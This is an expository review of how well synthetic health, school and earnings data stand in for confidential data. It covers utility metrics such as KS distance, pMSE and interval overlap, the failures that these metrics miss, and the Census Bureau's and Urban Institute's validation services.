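The children's data also show that synthetic data can match real data on average but miss its extremes. The longest real stay in intensive care was 73.3 days, but the longest synthetic stay was 34.3 days. The two sets of stays did not differ significantly in a statistical test (p = 0.96), because the test compares the values overall and one extreme stay hardly affects it. However, a script that made a table with one column for each of the first 40 days would run on the synthetic data and might fail on the real data.

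Foraker and colleagues explain that the software removes outliers to protect privacy. *Demonstrating an approach for evaluating synthetic geospatial and temporal epidemiologic data utility* (Thomas, Foraker and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,854,968 real American COVID-19 test records with a synthetic copy. One real patient had a recorded hospital stay of about −44,000 days, but the lowest value in the synthetic copy was about −175 days. Removing outliers had hidden an error that an analyst would have needed to see.

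A script that calculated the average stay would have printed 8.32 days on the synthetic data and 6.48 on the real data. Both numbers look reasonable, but that single record among 23,044 admissions pulled the real average down by almost two days. Thomas and colleagues, who include MDClone staff, count the smoothing as an advantage because it reduces the effect of bad data. It does help someone who only analyses the synthetic copy, but it makes a missing check harder to notice when the copy is used to test code. A careful programmer could still have noticed the problem, because the synthetic data contained a few stays of less than zero days. A script that used the median would have been safe, since the median was five days in both datasets.

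The synthetic data represented small places worst. National curves of tests, cases, admissions and deaths were very similar in the real and synthetic data, and so were ten curves from heavily tested zip codes. But 11,222 of the 17,041 zip codes (66%) were missing from the synthetic data, and nearly all of these had fewer than ten tests. Patients from the missing zip codes were older and lived in much smaller communities, with a median population of 7,935 compared with 28,479 for the rest. Among patients who died in hospital, the number of zip codes fell from 831 in the real data to 16 in the synthetic data.

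Suppose a programmer tests a script that maps deaths by zip code. On the synthetic data it draws 16 areas, but on the real data it must draw 831, most of them with very few deaths. Labels on the real map may overlap, and rates for tiny populations may be extreme. The synthetic column also contains the word "censored" in 44,337 rows where the software hid the zip code. A script that expects five digits could stop on these rows, although the real table has no such rows.

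Code did not necessarily transfer even where the synthetic data matched the real data's statistics almost perfectly. The synthetic table's layout differed from the standard one that the COVID-19 project uses for its real records, so Thomas and colleagues warn that tools built on the synthetic data would need changes before they could run on the real data. A dummy file with the correct layout would have been a better test of whether code would run than a nearly exact statistical copy.

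### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies use other software, and most also find close agreement. *Can Synthetic Data Allow for Smaller Sample Sizes in Chronic Urticaria Research?* (2025), a study of people with long-lasting hives, reports no significant differences between real and synthetic patients among those over 60, among overweight patients or within either sex. This is encouraging for subgroups, though a test can easily miss a real difference when the group is small.

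Synthetic data reproduces survival less consistently. *A framework to create, evaluate and select synthetic datasets for survival prediction* tested five cancer datasets. In four of them, every synthetic-data estimate of how a characteristic affected survival fell within the confidence interval from the real data. But in a study of breast cancer registries summarised by Omnicuris (2026), a medical education company, synthetic data failed to reproduce survival accurately despite having a realistic structure.

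*Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?* (Kapar, Günther and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It used synthetic data to repeat six published studies, most of them based on a large German health survey. The data came from adversarial random forests, a method that sorts real records into groups within which the characteristics are roughly unrelated, then draws each value separately within a group. The studies ranged from 262 participants, in research on children's physical activity, to 113,527, in research on loneliness during the pandemic. The synthetic results closely matched the originals throughout, even in a dataset with a third of its values missing.

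Kapar and colleagues are testing their own method, and they made 2,000 synthetic datasets for each study. Their main comparison uses the median result, but a programmer would normally receive only one dataset, which could be further off. They also report the spread, which shows how much single datasets vary.

They also found that the synthetic data improved when they included only the variables an analysis needed and calculated derived variables beforehand. For example, they could subtract one blood pressure reading from another in the real data and synthesise only the difference. This helps someone who wants an accurate preview of the results. But a programmer who has to write the subtraction and handle patients with only one reading would be better off with the two original columns.

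## How synthetic data is scored and what the scores miss

The hospital studies compared real and synthetic results one at a time. A data holder deciding whether a synthetic file is good enough usually wants a number instead, and can choose from dozens of utility metrics. *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (Snoke, Raab and colleagues, 2016) divides these metrics into two kinds. General metrics measure how closely the whole synthetic table resembles the real one. Specific metrics measure how closely the results of one analysis on the synthetic table match its results on the real one.

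Specific metrics are closer to what a researcher cares about, but data holders seldom know in advance what analyses people will run. Even when they do, Snoke and colleagues warn against building the synthetic data around a planned analysis. The analyst's model would then fit the synthetic data well even if the model left out something important in the real data, and the analyst would have no reason to look for the omission.

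### Comparing whole tables

The simplest general metrics compare one column at a time. For numbers, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) defines as:

$$KS = \max_x \left| F_{real}(x) - F_{syn}(x) \right|$$

Here F(x) is the share of values at or below x. If 60% of real patients and 55% of synthetic patients are 50 or younger, and the gap is no wider at any other age, the distance is 0.05. The *KSComplement* score in SDV, a widely used synthetic data library, is one minus this distance, so the best score is 1.

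For categories, SDV uses the total variation distance, where R and S are the real and synthetic shares of each category:

$$TVD = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\omega} \left| R_\omega - S_\omega \right|$$

This is the share of synthetic rows that would have to change category for the two columns to match. Both SDV scores ignore missing values.

The Hellinger distance works for both kinds of column, once numbers are in groups. It compares the square roots of the real shares p and the synthetic shares q:

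$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left( \sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i} \right)^2}$$

The score runs from 0 for identical columns to 1 for columns with no values in common. *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health* uses it partly because extreme values affect it less than they affect some alternatives. That is sensible for describing most of a column, but programs often break because of extreme values.

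Column scores reveal nothing about relationships. The NHS file in which a 5-year-old may appear in geriatrics would do well on all of them. The propensity-score mean squared error, or pMSE, covers the whole table. The data holder stacks the real and synthetic rows together, labels each row with its source and trains a model to guess the label from the other columns. For each row i, the model gives a probability p̂ that the row is synthetic. The score is:

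$$pMSE = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \hat{p}_i - c \right)^2$$

N is the total number of rows in both tables, and c is the fraction of those rows that are synthetic, usually one half. When the tables are of equal size, a model that can't tell them apart gives every row a probability of 0.5, and the score is 0. If the model identifies every row correctly and with certainty, the score is 0.25, the maximum.

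Even a perfect generator won't score exactly 0, because the model will find some accidental differences between any two samples. Snoke and colleagues worked out how large the score should be by chance when the scoring model is a logistic regression with k parameters and the tables are the same size:

$$E[pMSE] = \frac{k-1}{8N}$$

Dividing the actual score by this value gives the pMSE ratio, which should be about 1 if the synthetic data come from the right model. In a simulation with ten columns and 5,000 rows per table, the ratio was about 1 when the model was right. When the synthetic data ignored the relationships between columns, the ratio was 21 if the correlations in the real data were 0.1 and 158 if they were 0.9.

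Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021), in *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*, suggest aiming for ratios below 10. This rule of thumb comes from experience and concerns whether an analyst would reach different conclusions, not whether code would run. They also found that the choice of scoring model matters more than the choice between pMSE and other measures, most of which rise and fall together.

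### Comparing the results of one analysis

A researcher who fits a regression gets an estimate with a confidence interval, and the real and synthetic data give two such intervals. The interval overlap, as Snoke and colleagues define it, averages the share of the real interval that the two have in common and the share of the synthetic one. If w is the width of the part they have in common and L is the length of each interval, the formula is:

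$$IO = \frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{w}{L_{real}} + \frac{w}{L_{syn}} \right)$$

The width of the overlap, w, is the lower of the two upper ends minus the higher of the two lower ends. Identical intervals score 1, and intervals that do not meet have a negative score. Raab made synthetic records of Edinburgh households from the 1901 census and used them to predict which households had servants. The average overlap was 68%, although none of the models tried led to different conclusions from those drawn from the real data. *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned* (Stanley and Totty, 2024) uses interval overlap, among other measures, for American earnings data.

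For predictive models, the usual specific metric comes from training on synthetic data and testing on real data. The data holder trains one model on real records and another on synthetic records, then tests both on real records that neither has used:

$$\Delta = AUC_{real \rightarrow real} - AUC_{syn \rightarrow real}$$

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. If a model trained on synthetic data has nearly the same AUC as one trained on real data, the synthetic data were about as good for training. The sepsis comparison at the American hospital system was this kind of test.

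### How well the scores predict useful data

El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2022), in *Utility Metrics for Evaluating Synthetic Health Data Generation Methods*, tested whether general metrics predict specific ones. They used three kinds of generator to make synthetic versions of each of 30 health datasets. They then ranked the generators by six general metrics and compared these rankings with how much the accuracy of a logistic regression differed between real and synthetic data.

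All six metrics did much better than chance. On the scale of the statistical test, random rankings would average 360 and perfect rankings would score 420. The metrics scored between 384 and 398 for one measure of accuracy and between 392 and 409 for another. A form of the Hellinger distance that covers all the columns together narrowly scored highest on both measures. *Should we synthesize more than we need*, a later study of medical data, relied on these results to choose its general metric.

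This helps someone choosing a generator. It's less useful to a programmer who has received one synthetic file, because El Emam and colleagues averaged each score over 20 files from the same generator and tested only one type of analysis. The three generators also worked very differently, which probably made them easier to rank.

Other assessments are less favourable. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) cites research finding that statistical similarity is not a good predictor of how well synthetic data serve a later task. *Position* (2025) examined pairs of metrics, in which one measures how realistic the synthetic rows are and the other measures how much of the variety in the real data they cover. All of them failed many basic checks, including some designed for tables. El Emam and colleagues tested different metrics, so their result and this one can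 both be right.

In *OmniSynth*, Zhu, Doremus and colleagues (2026) damaged copies of two health datasets in known ways to see whether the scores would fall. Overall similarity scores fell as the team added more noise, as they should. But the metric for correlations hardly changed when they introduced a false relationship between two columns. The same amount of damage also produced different scores in the two datasets, so a score of 0.9 for one hospital's file can't be compared with 0.9 for another's.

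Researchers who used the school data that Ito and colleagues shared could not tell from its general scores how many findings would fail on the real data. The three yearly files had similar scores, but the researchers' confirmation rates were 39%, 27% and 50%. These differences could be due to chance, because there were only 25 requests to check findings on the real data. The researchers reported that most of the findings held up in only one request, while the findings held up partly in 16 and not at all in eight.

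Inoue and Yasutake (2026), in *What Fidelity Metrics Miss*, found one possible reason in later data from the same platform. For each week of term, they linked pupils with similar study times and counted the resulting groups. In two of the four yearly cohorts, the average number of groups in the synthetic data was close to the real average. But in every cohort, the number varied more over the term in the real data than in the synthetic data, by a factor of 2.6 to 4.9. The synthetic pupils also studied more in exam weeks, unlike the real ones.

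The usual scores for these files summarise each pupil's whole term, so they do not measure whether the weeks differ from one another as they should. A script that flags weeks when study habits suddenly change might find nothing to flag in the synthetic file, and most of its code would go untested. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with formal privacy guarantees, states more generally that standard metrics are not sufficient when the order of rows in time matters.

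Knexus Research's *Creating and Validating Synthetic Data*, a report on a project for American statistical agencies, describes a test in which users tried out a public dataset and two synthetic versions of it however they liked. The company ran the test because it thought that even thorough scoring might not cover the ways people would use the data. In nearly all cases the users found that the results agreed, which surprised many of them. As with the COVID-19 test records, though, close agreement does not mean that code will transfer to the real data.

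### A missing-data code in one row out of a hundred

Suppose a real table has 100,000 patients. Nobody measured body mass index for 1,000 of them, and the hospital's software stored the code 999 instead. The other 99,000 values average 27. The synthetic table also has 100,000 rows. Its values have the same distribution as those 99,000, so it contains no 999s.

A script that averages the column prints 27 on the synthetic data. On the real data it prints:

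$$0.99 \times 27 + 0.01 \times 999 = 26.73 + 9.99 = 36.72$$

An average of 36.7 would mean the typical patient was severely obese. A doctor would notice this, but might not if the script used the column only as one input to a risk score.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the columns is 0.01, so SDV's score would be 0.99. If the hospital had used blanks instead of the code, the score would be a perfect 1, because SDV ignores blanks.

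The pMSE looks just as good. An ideal classifier knows that every row with a 999 is real and gives it a probability of 0. Of the other 199,000 rows, 100,000 are synthetic, so each gets a probability of about 0.5025. The score is therefore:

$$pMSE = \frac{1{,}000 \times 0.5^2 + 199{,}000 \times 0.00251^2}{200{,}000} \approx \frac{250 + 1.3}{200{,}000} \approx 0.00126$$

This is about 0.5% of the maximum score of 0.25. In the simulation by Snoke and colleagues, synthetic data with almost no flaws had a nearly identical score of 0.00124.

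The ratio to chance can make the problem much easier to notice. If the scoring model only has to learn whether a value is 999, it has two parameters, and the score expected by chance is 1/1,600,000. The actual score is about 2,000 times higher. In the simulation, the ratio was only 1.8 because the tables were smaller and the model had 56 parameters.

However, only someone who already knew about the code would build such a simple scoring model. A data holder who knew less would use a general one, and there are at least three ways in which it could fail to raise the alarm:

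- **Too many parameters.** For a table of ten columns, Raab and colleagues describe a logistic model with 753 parameters, which covers every pair of columns. With that many, the score expected by chance rises to about 0.00047. Even if the model detected the code perfectly, the ratio would be between 3 and 4, well under 10.
- **Grouped values.** If the data holder sorts body mass into five groups of equal size before scoring, the 999s end up in the top group with the heaviest patients. The ratio falls from about 2,000 to about 10, which is on the borderline.
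- **A cautious decision tree.** A tree splits the rows by asking questions such as whether body mass is above 100. That question would explain only half of 1% of the variation in the labels. A tree that requires at least 1% would not split at all, and Snoke and colleagues note that a tree with no splits gives a pMSE of exactly 0.

Raab and colleagues describe software that lets the data holder declare a code as a separate kind of missing value, as they do for incomes recorded as −8. Scores for single columns can then work well. In their example, the ratio for body weight was 53, while no other column had a ratio above 3. A plot showed that the synthetic data had too many missing weights.

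A specific metric would also detect the 999s. If the ordinary values have a standard deviation of 5, the confidence interval for the real average runs from about 36.1 to 37.3, while the synthetic interval is very narrow and lies around 27, so the overlap is far below zero. But this depends on the data holder running the script exactly as the analyst wrote it. Most statisticians would remove the 999s first and find almost perfect overlap.

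Raab explains that data holders often correct the original data before they make a synthetic version, and then compare the synthetic version with the corrected data. In the Edinburgh census, Raab removed seven households with no family member over 15, in which children had been left in the care of servants. A script that divides by the number of family members over 15 would run on the cleaned table and on any synthetic copy of it, but would try to divide by zero on the original records.

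Training on synthetic data and testing on real data would be a weaker check in this example. If the code is equally common among patients with and without the outcome, only about 2% of the patient pairs used to compute the AUC include a patient with a 999, so the AUC can change by at most about 0.02, even if the model gives each of those 1,000 patients an absurd risk.

A fault can also be much rarer than one row in a hundred. Suppose that just one of the 100,000 real rows has the text "unknown" for body mass. A script that converts the column to numbers would stop there. Even with an ideal classifier and only two parameters, the pMSE would be about 0.00000125, which is twice the level expected by chance and too little to reject a synthetic file. A program has to process every row and may fail on one, but a single row hardly affects these metrics because they all average over rows or compare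 shares of them.

### What a program needs from the data

Most of the properties that code relies on do not affect the common metrics at all, or affect them very little.

| Property | What can go wrong on the real data | What the data holder could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Unique keys | A patient number appears twice, so a join duplicates rows | Number of repeated keys |
| Links between tables | Treatments with no matching patient disappear from the analysis | Number of unmatched records |
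| Order of dates | A stay ends before it starts and has a negative length | Number of pairs in the wrong order |
| Text formats | A date in an unexpected format stops the script or becomes blank | Patterns used in each column |
| Codes for missing values | The script treats 999 as a measurement | Codes and how often each occurs |
| Number of rows | The script runs out of memory | Approximate size of each table |

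A good score may have little to do with whether code will run, partly because the score can ignore the number of rows. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares shares, so a synthetic table of 1,000 patients could match a real table of 50 million almost perfectly, and the Pharmacy First script would still have run out of memory on the real one.

SDV already includes structural checks for unique keys, links between tables, date and text formats, and "business rules", which could include a rule that no stay ends before it starts. Zhu and colleagues point out that most existing metrics either ignore missing values or drop incomplete rows before scoring. They propose four new metrics, which compare how often each column is blank, which columns tend to be blank together, and how well the other columns predict a blank. These metrics would still count a 999 as an ordinary number unless someone converted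 it to a blank first.

Structural checks can also miss real values that never occur in the synthetic file, which a programmer needs to find. According to an older version of its documentation, SDV checks that synthetic numbers are within the real range and that synthetic categories exist in the real data. This kind of check is meant to find impossible synthetic values. In the body mass example, the real range extends to 999 and every synthetic value is inside it, so the column scores 100%.

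Nearly all of these comparisons need the real data. SDV's *Diagnostic Report API*, for example, takes the real table as one of its inputs, so only someone with access to the real data can run it. A researcher with only the synthetic file can confirm that every patient number in it is unique, but this doesn't show that the real ones are.

A researcher can run part of the test by Inoue and Yasutake without seeing a real record. It shuffles each column of the synthetic data within each week, which destroys any relationship between the columns, and checks whether the shuffled data look different from the unshuffled data. Three of the four synthetic school files did not clearly differ from their shuffled versions, a sign that they contained little structure. But passing this check is only weak evidence that synthetic data resemble real data. When Inoue and Yasutake made synthetic data from a crude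 statistical model, it differed from its shuffled version even more sharply than the real data did, although its number of groups was off by 28% to 143%.

A data holder could publish most of the counts in the table above alongside a synthetic file, after rounding and checking them for disclosure. This would take less work than building a better generator, and a programmer could use the counts to add faults to the synthetic data by hand. But somebody would have to think of each fault first, as with OpenSAFELY's custom tables.

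Specific metrics are also available too late to predict whether a researcher's code will run on the real data. To calculate the interval overlap for the researcher's own analysis, the data holder must first run that code on the real data. The overlap can still help explain a surprising result.

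## US Census Bureau: the same code on synthetic and confidential earnings data

Since about 2007, researchers outside the US Census Bureau have been able to write code on a synthetic file of Americans' earnings and ask the bureau to run it on the confidential original. Two economists at the bureau, Stanley and Totty, ran their own analyses on both files and published the results side by side. Many of the results agreed, but some kinds of analysis almost always gave different results on the two files.

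### Two files and a validation service

The confidential file, the Gold Standard File, covers roughly 783,000 people. It combines their tax and Social Security records with their answers to a household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP). The public version is the SIPP Synthetic Beta. The bureau created the first version in 2003 and released the current one, version 7, in 2018.

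The bureau synthesised the variables one at a time. For each variable, it fitted a regression to the confidential file, then used it to draw a value for every person based on the values already synthesised. For example, it might predict education from age and sex, then earnings from education and the previous year's earnings. The bureau made four synthetic files this way, and researchers run their analysis on all four and average the estimates.

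Version 7 also imitates the pattern of missing values. Stanley and Totty compared the share of people with missing survey earnings in each month, and the synthetic and confidential files never differed by more than 0.41 percentage points. A script that mishandles missing values is therefore likely to go wrong on the synthetic file first, where the researcher can see the problem.

The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* sets out the rules for validation. Researchers apply for access, download the files and write their code in the statistics packages SAS or Stata. The code must run without errors on the synthetic data before the bureau accepts it. Staff then run it on the confidential file, check that the output doesn't disclose confidential information and email the approved results. If the code produces errors on the confidential file, they send it back for correction. A simple request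 can take as little as seven working days, but the bureau doesn't promise a date and processes uploads only twice a month.

The service still appears to be open. In September 2026 its web page offered access and free validation "as resources permit", though the bureau had last revised the page in July 2025. The tax and benefit records in the data only run to 2014.

### Results from both files

Stanley and Totty calculated more than 500 statistics from each file, on subjects such as wage gaps, retirement and the value of schooling. They measured the error in each synthetic result as a percentage of the confidential one. The median error was 8% for descriptive results, such as averages and counts, and 24% for results from regressions and similar models.

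One study of disability insurance accounts for much of that difference. Stanley and Totty's later chapter, *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, reports that the median error for models falls to 12% without that study. The study looked at whether people had any earnings before and after they became disabled. If a person really earned nothing and the synthetic file gives them $5, the error hardly affects average earnings, but the person now counts as working. In one version of the analysis, the effect of receiving benefits was more than ten times as large in the confidential file as in the synthetic one.

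A similar problem appeared when the economists added up monthly earnings to get annual ones. Over a full year, 68% of people in the confidential sample had positive survey earnings, compared with 75% in the synthetic sample. Checking only the monthly columns would not have revealed this problem, because the share of people with positive earnings in any single month differed by at most 2.45 percentage points between the files. The annual gap is probably larger because real people without work often earn nothing all year, while the synthetic file spreads some of the zeros across different people and months, and one positive month makes the annual total positive.

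Stanley and Totty also compared the conclusions a researcher would draw from 94 regression estimates. Of these estimates, 79% had the same sign in the synthetic and confidential files.

| What happened in the synthetic file | Estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as in the confidential file | 59 | 63% |
| A statistically significant relationship disappeared | 31 | 33% |
| A relationship appeared that the confidential file did not support | 2 | 2% |
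| A significant relationship reversed direction | 2 | 2% |

The figure in the last row may be too low, because the article's text describes three reversals in an analysis of missing earnings and another in an analysis of schooling. Even so, lost relationships were by far the most common kind of disagreement.

### Outside data merged after synthesis

The worst results came from models that used data from outside the file. To study minimum wages, Stanley and Totty matched public figures for each state's minimum wage to people by state and year. In the confidential file, increases in the minimum wage raised teenage workers' wages, as other research had found. The synthetic file showed no such relationship, and the estimate was slightly negative.

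The synthetic file was very unlikely to give the right answer, because minimum wages were not used to generate it. Suppose Ohio raises its minimum wage, Indiana does not, and real teenagers in Ohio start to earn more. The generator bases a synthetic teenager's earnings on characteristics such as age, education and past earnings. Unless its model also allows earnings to change differently in each state, the synthetic teenagers in Ohio get no raise. The researcher's script later adds the higher minimum wage to their records, but their earnings do not reflect it.

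The script matches every row and finishes without an error message, because both files have valid states and years. This is a good way to test the merge code, but it tests the research question very poorly. The same would happen with local unemployment rates, air pollution or any other outside data, unless the synthetic file already contained something with most of the same information.

### Models that follow one person

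Models that follow the same person over time also did badly. Economists often use them to control for differences between people that the data do not record, such as ability. One common method subtracts each person's average earnings from their earnings each year, leaving only the changes over time.

The bureau's generator modelled the level of earnings in each year, taking account of the previous year's earnings, but did not directly model the change from one year to the next. Suppose a real worker earns $30,000, $31,000 and $32,000 in three successive years, and a synthetic worker earns $30,000, $36,000 and $27,000. Both average $31,000, so they look alike in a comparison of averages. Subtracting each year's earnings from the next year's gives the real worker two rises of $1,000, and the synthetic worker a meaningless rise of $6,000 and fall of $9,000.

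Stanley and Totty calculated how much each person's earnings varied over the years, and the average was about twice as high in the synthetic file as in the confidential one. The extra variation hides real effects. In ordinary regressions on data from an earlier study of schooling, an extra year of education raised earnings by 9.2% in the confidential file and 7.0% in the synthetic one. In regressions that compared each person only with themselves, the figures were 7.7% and 4.2%.

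The economists reran ten estimates from more elaborate models of this kind in the same study. All ten were positive and significant in the confidential file, but only one was both positive and significant in the synthetic file.

However, one model that followed people over time gave nearly the same result on the synthetic and confidential data. Men whose birth dates made them eligible for the Vietnam War draft later earned 11.4% less in the confidential data and 11.7% less in the synthetic data. The type of model is therefore only a rough guide to whether a synthetic result will hold on the confidential data.

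### Why the authors call these results a floor

Stanley and Totty expect future synthetic data to do better. The method behind the Synthetic Beta was state of the art in 2003, but newer methods based on decision trees are easier to use and can be more accurate. Stanley and Totty also suggest that modelling changes in earnings directly would have helped with analyses that follow individuals over time. The bureau had already taken this approach in a synthetic file of businesses.

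Another reason they give is that they counted every difference between the files as an error in the synthetic one. But the confidential file also has errors, because people misreport their earnings or skip questions, so some of the differences may not have moved the results further from the truth.

The first argument is convincing for relationships among variables that the generator includes. It is weaker for data merged afterwards, since even a better generator would not model a variable, such as the minimum wage, that it was never given. A synthetic file with stricter privacy protection or far fewer people could also easily do worse, as the Japanese school data did. Stanley and Totty caution that they tested only one dataset, made with one method.

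### Lost findings and false ones

Real relationships disappeared more often than false ones appeared, partly because synthesis weakened relationships, moving estimates closer to zero, and partly because the synthetic results had wider confidence intervals. The average interval was 0.069 wide in the confidential file and 0.129 wide in the synthetic one. For example, an estimate of 0.05 with an interval of average width would be significant in the confidential file, where the interval would run from about 0.016 to 0.084 and exclude zero. The same estimate would not be significant in the synthetic file, because the interval would run from about −0.014 to 0.114.

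The results also depended on which relationships Stanley and Totty tested. They concentrated on well-known ones, most of which exist in the real data, so their tests could reveal many missed relationships but few false ones. A researcher who tried hundreds of speculative relationships on synthetic data would have more chances to find a false one.

The wider intervals come from a formula that the bureau recommends to its users. It takes account of how much a result varies among the four synthetic files. A researcher who treats one synthetic file as ordinary data gets intervals that are too narrow, and false findings become more likely. The simplest case is an average. Suppose a generator learns the average and spread of a column from *n* real people and then draws *m* synthetic people. If σ is the standard deviation of the column, the true standard error of the synthetic average and the one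 that ordinary software reports are:

$$SE_{true} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}} \qquad SE_{reported} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The software calculates the error from the number of synthetic people, *m*, without accounting for the number of real people, *n*, on whom they are based. With 1,000 of each, the true error is 1.4 times the reported one, and a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 17% of the time. With 10,000 synthetic people based on the same 1,000 real ones, the rate rises to about 55%, because the extra rows reduce the reported error without adding any information.

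The low confirmation rate for the school data showed that false findings can be common in practice. That rate is the share of findings from the synthetic data that were confirmed, so it is not directly comparable with the table above. By the table's counts, at most 60 of the 94 estimates were significant in the Synthetic Beta, and four of those were wrong. This is much better than the result for the school data, but the Synthetic Beta is a larger file, and the estimates were of relationships that economists already expected to find.

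### Choosing the wrong model

Validation corrects wrong numbers only in the analysis the researcher requests, so it does not help if the synthetic data have already led the researcher to request the wrong one.

Stanley and Totty's work on schooling contains a good example. People who stay in school longer may earn more partly because they are more able, so a simple regression can mislead. One well-known method uses season of birth to separate the effect of schooling from that of ability. American children born early in the year tended to start school older, so they reached the legal leaving age after less schooling. The method works if season of birth affects earnings only through schooling.

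In the confidential file, people born later in the year had more schooling, and this method estimated the return to an extra year at 22%. The synthetic file lacked the link between season of birth and schooling because the model for education did not include the birth date from administrative records. On that file, the method estimated a return of 11% to 13%, which was not statistically significant.

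An analyst using this method normally first checks that season of birth is related to schooling. That check would fail on the synthetic file, so a careful analyst would abandon the method and submit a simpler regression. The bureau would run that regression and return a correct result for it, and nobody would learn that the better method worked on the real data. An agent that tries several models and keeps the one with the best diagnostics could make the same choice in seconds, perhaps without mentioning the models it rejected.

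Dropping a variable can do similar damage. Suppose each year of schooling raises earnings by 8%, each year of work experience raises them by 3%, and each extra year of schooling comes with one year less experience on average. If experience appears unimportant in the synthetic data, an analyst may leave it out. On the confidential file, the regression will then estimate the return to schooling at about 5% instead of 8%, because people with more schooling also have less experience. The estimate will be wrong even though the code runs and the bureau validates the output. A rule that removed everything insignificant in the synthetic file would have discarded 31 of Stanley and Totty's 94 estimates that were significant in the confidential one.

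In one published study, the economist Marianne Bertrand and two colleagues examined how much of a couple's income the wife earned. In other data, the number of couples dropped sharply at the point where the wife began to earn more than the husband. The Synthetic Beta showed no such drop. They asked for validation anyway, and the drop appeared in the confidential file. Vilhuber and Abowd (2015) present this as both a success and a warning in their preliminary report, *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server*. It was a success partly because the researchers had seen the drop elsewhere and so had a reason to request validation. Someone who had only the synthetic file might have abandoned the idea.

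Analysts can also carry a synthetic result into the real run by typing it into their code. Vilhuber (2024), in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale*, mentions researchers who wrote intermediate findings into their programs as fixed values. In Python, the mistake could look like this:

```python
cutoff = 24500   # median earnings in the synthetic file
low_paid = people["earnings"] < cutoff
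```

On the confidential file, this script would still use the synthetic median and would put some people in the wrong group without an error message. The remedy is to have the program calculate the value again:

```python
cutoff = people["earnings"].median()
low_paid = people["earnings"] < cutoff
```

The choice of model is harder to fix in this way. A researcher could submit several plausible models, including those that failed on the synthetic data, and compare them on the confidential file. But each extra model adds output for staff to check, and the bureau limits how much output each project can have. It also recommends saving requests for final results, which encourages researchers to choose their model while they can see only the synthetic data.

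Like the Bennett Institute, Stanley and Totty see a benefit in making researchers choose an analysis before they see the real results. But a researcher who chooses it by exploring the synthetic file may base it on a pattern that doesn't exist in the real data.

### Code that ran on one computer and not on another

Many failures had nothing to do with the data, so even perfect synthetic data would not have prevented them. Stanley and Totty, who used to support the validation service, recall that code often broke on the bureau's computers because a dependency was missing or software versions conflicted. For example, a Stata program might call an add-on that the researcher had installed months earlier and forgotten. The program would run on the researcher's computer but stop immediately on the bureau's.

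The bureau's current instructions require code that is compatible with SAS 9.4 M8 or Stata/SE 18.0. They also require forward slashes in file paths, because paths with backslashes work on Windows but not on the bureau's Linux machines. Staff vet the code and run it by hand, but they do not help with technical problems on researchers' own computers.

An earlier arrangement was meant to avoid these problems by having researchers work on a shared server. From 2010, they could log in to the Synthetic Data Server at Cornell University, which held the Synthetic Beta and the bureau's synthetic file of businesses. The server offered only software that the bureau also had. Lars Vilhuber, who helped run it until the last public version closed in 2022, reports that code still failed during validation even though the two environments were very similar. Staff had to debug the code themselves or send it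 back to the researcher, sometimes more than once.

Vilhuber attributes many of the failures to the way social scientists work. They often run commands one at a time, look at each result and decide what to do next. A program assembled from those commands afterwards may leave out a step or depend on something still in the computer's memory. Among more than 8,000 code packages accompanying prominent economics articles, only 30% had a main script that could run everything.

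By the end, the Cornell server had about 300 registered users, but few of them got to validation. Vilhuber and Abowd found that by August 2015 only five of 79 projects on the business data had requested it, and three of those asked for more results than the disclosure rules allowed. In *Challenges of Synthetic ACS microdata*, Ruggles counts some 170 users of the Synthetic Beta in the first seven years, about 15 of them with validated results. These figures do not show how many of the others had code that failed. Some only tried out the data, and others used it to prepare for direct access to confidential records, which could take more than a year to obtain.

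The synthetic results also matched the confidential results much better in some validated projects than in others. For six requests, Vilhuber reports average overlaps between the synthetic and confidential confidence intervals ranging from 0.10 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. Both extremes came from the same business file. Almost none of the published articles used the synthetic results.

At first, researchers received validated results within weeks. Later the bureau introduced disclosure procedures that did not fit the validation process, and the wait became much longer. Ruggles, a critic of the bureau's plans for synthetic data, argues that manual validation could never support the American Community Survey, the bureau's most popular survey. He estimates that staff would have to validate tens of thousands of analyses a year.

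Vilhuber proposes containers as a remedy. A container is a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, so that the program runs the same way on any suitable computer. The agency would supply the container, the researcher would develop the analysis inside it, and an automatic test would confirm that the analysis ran from start to finish before anyone ran it on the confidential data. This should prevent most failures caused by missing add-ons and differences in software versions. It would not prevent a crash on an unexpected value, and somebody would still have to check the output.

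Vilhuber also argues that if validation took hours instead of weeks, the synthetic data would not need to be so accurate. Researchers would have less reason to rely on synthetic estimates if they could quickly see the real ones. Faster validation would also reduce the danger of choosing the wrong model, as long as the agency allowed enough results for researchers to try more than one model.

### An automated server for tax data

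The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has been building a system for confidential tax records that would avoid most of the manual work. Mendonca, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype*. A researcher writes an R script using synthetic tax data and submits it. The server runs the script on the confidential data and adds random noise to the results to protect privacy, so that staff do not have to check each one. Each researcher has a limited privacy budget and can use more of it to get more accurate or additional results.

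Automation limits which analyses a researcher can run. According to *Protecting Privacy and Expanding Access in a Modern Administrative Tax Data System*, the prototype could produce tables and linear and logistic regressions. At a conference in February 2026, however, the Urban Institute said it was still working to add linear regression. In *Building an Automated Validation Server Prototype*, Tyagi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) list survey weights and joins to outside datasets among the features they had yet to provide.

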